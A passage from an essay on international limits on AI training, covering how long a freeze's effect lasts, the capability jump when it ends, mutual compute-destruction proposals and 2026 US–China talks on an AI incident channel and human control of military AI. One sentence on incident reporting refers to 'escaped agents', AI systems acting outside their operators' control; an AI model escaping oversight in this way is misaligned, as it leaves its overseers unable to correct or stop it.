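| Chips and methods | 20 | 4 months |
| Methods only | 13 | 11 months |
| Chips only | 7 | 17 months |
| Neither | 0 | 24 months |

A freeze that stopped only training would therefore lose most of its effect soon after it ended. In practice, more of the effect would probably last, because researchers who can't test ideas at full scale will find fewer good ones. The range around Ho and colleagues' estimates is also wide. If gw's account of OpenAI's delayed pretraining gains is right, the sudden fall in the company's loss scores is a small example of what would happen when a freeze ended.

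Supporters of limits reply that capability would still be no higher after the jump than it would have been without the freeze, and that safety researchers would have had two years to work on models that weren't changing. Both points are true, but the jump would compress up to 20 months of progress into the few months a training run takes, leaving people less time to notice trouble. Supporters also suggest that governments raise the ceiling gradually, which would work only if the limit ended by agreement rather than by collapse. Another option is to cap chips and research as well as training. The bottom row of the table supports this, but it is much more intrusive.

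The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" in case the deal collapses, so that neither country could expect to leave and race ahead with its chips intact. Each government would have to give a rival the power to destroy some of its most valuable infrastructure, and it is difficult to imagine either one agreeing to that before it was very frightened.

### Washington and Beijing

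Trump has consistently opposed slowing down. He attacked international control of AI at the United Nations, and he told reporters in Ireland in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins." In terms of the payoff table, he talks as if racing alone were worth a great deal and *d* were small.

Trump still met President Xi Jinping in Washington for three days that month, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The summit produced no major breakthroughs. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that the governments planned a further exchange in November and that Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want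 to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI vital to global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends a promise that President Biden and Xi made in 2024 about nuclear weapons. The new agreement is a modest safeguard on how armies use AI, and it does not require either country to give up any chips, training or research. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the meeting.

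The incident channel could matter more than it seems to, because governments that tell each other about escaped agents are more likely to arrive at similar estimates of the danger, and the example above suggests that an agreement needs both of them to be worried. But the channel is only for reporting accidents, and nothing the two countries have announced would let either one check the other's training, as inspectors in data centres could. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they already have tariffs to discuss as well.

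An agreement would have to outlast the people who signed it. An American president can make one without the Senate, as Obama did with Iran, but the next president can abandon it as easily. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, which would require many votes from both parties. Even a ratified treaty offers limited protection, since the United States withdrew from arms treaties with Russia in 2002 and 2019. China's leaders do not face elections, but the country has few independent journalists or courts that could expose a secret programme.

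An agreement to limit AI would come under financial pressure before the next election. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. A limit strict enough to slow research would lower the share prices of many AI-dependent companies, and voters would see the loss in their pension accounts within days. They would not see the catastrophe that the limit might have prevented, so a government would be under the most pressure to drop the limit while it was working.
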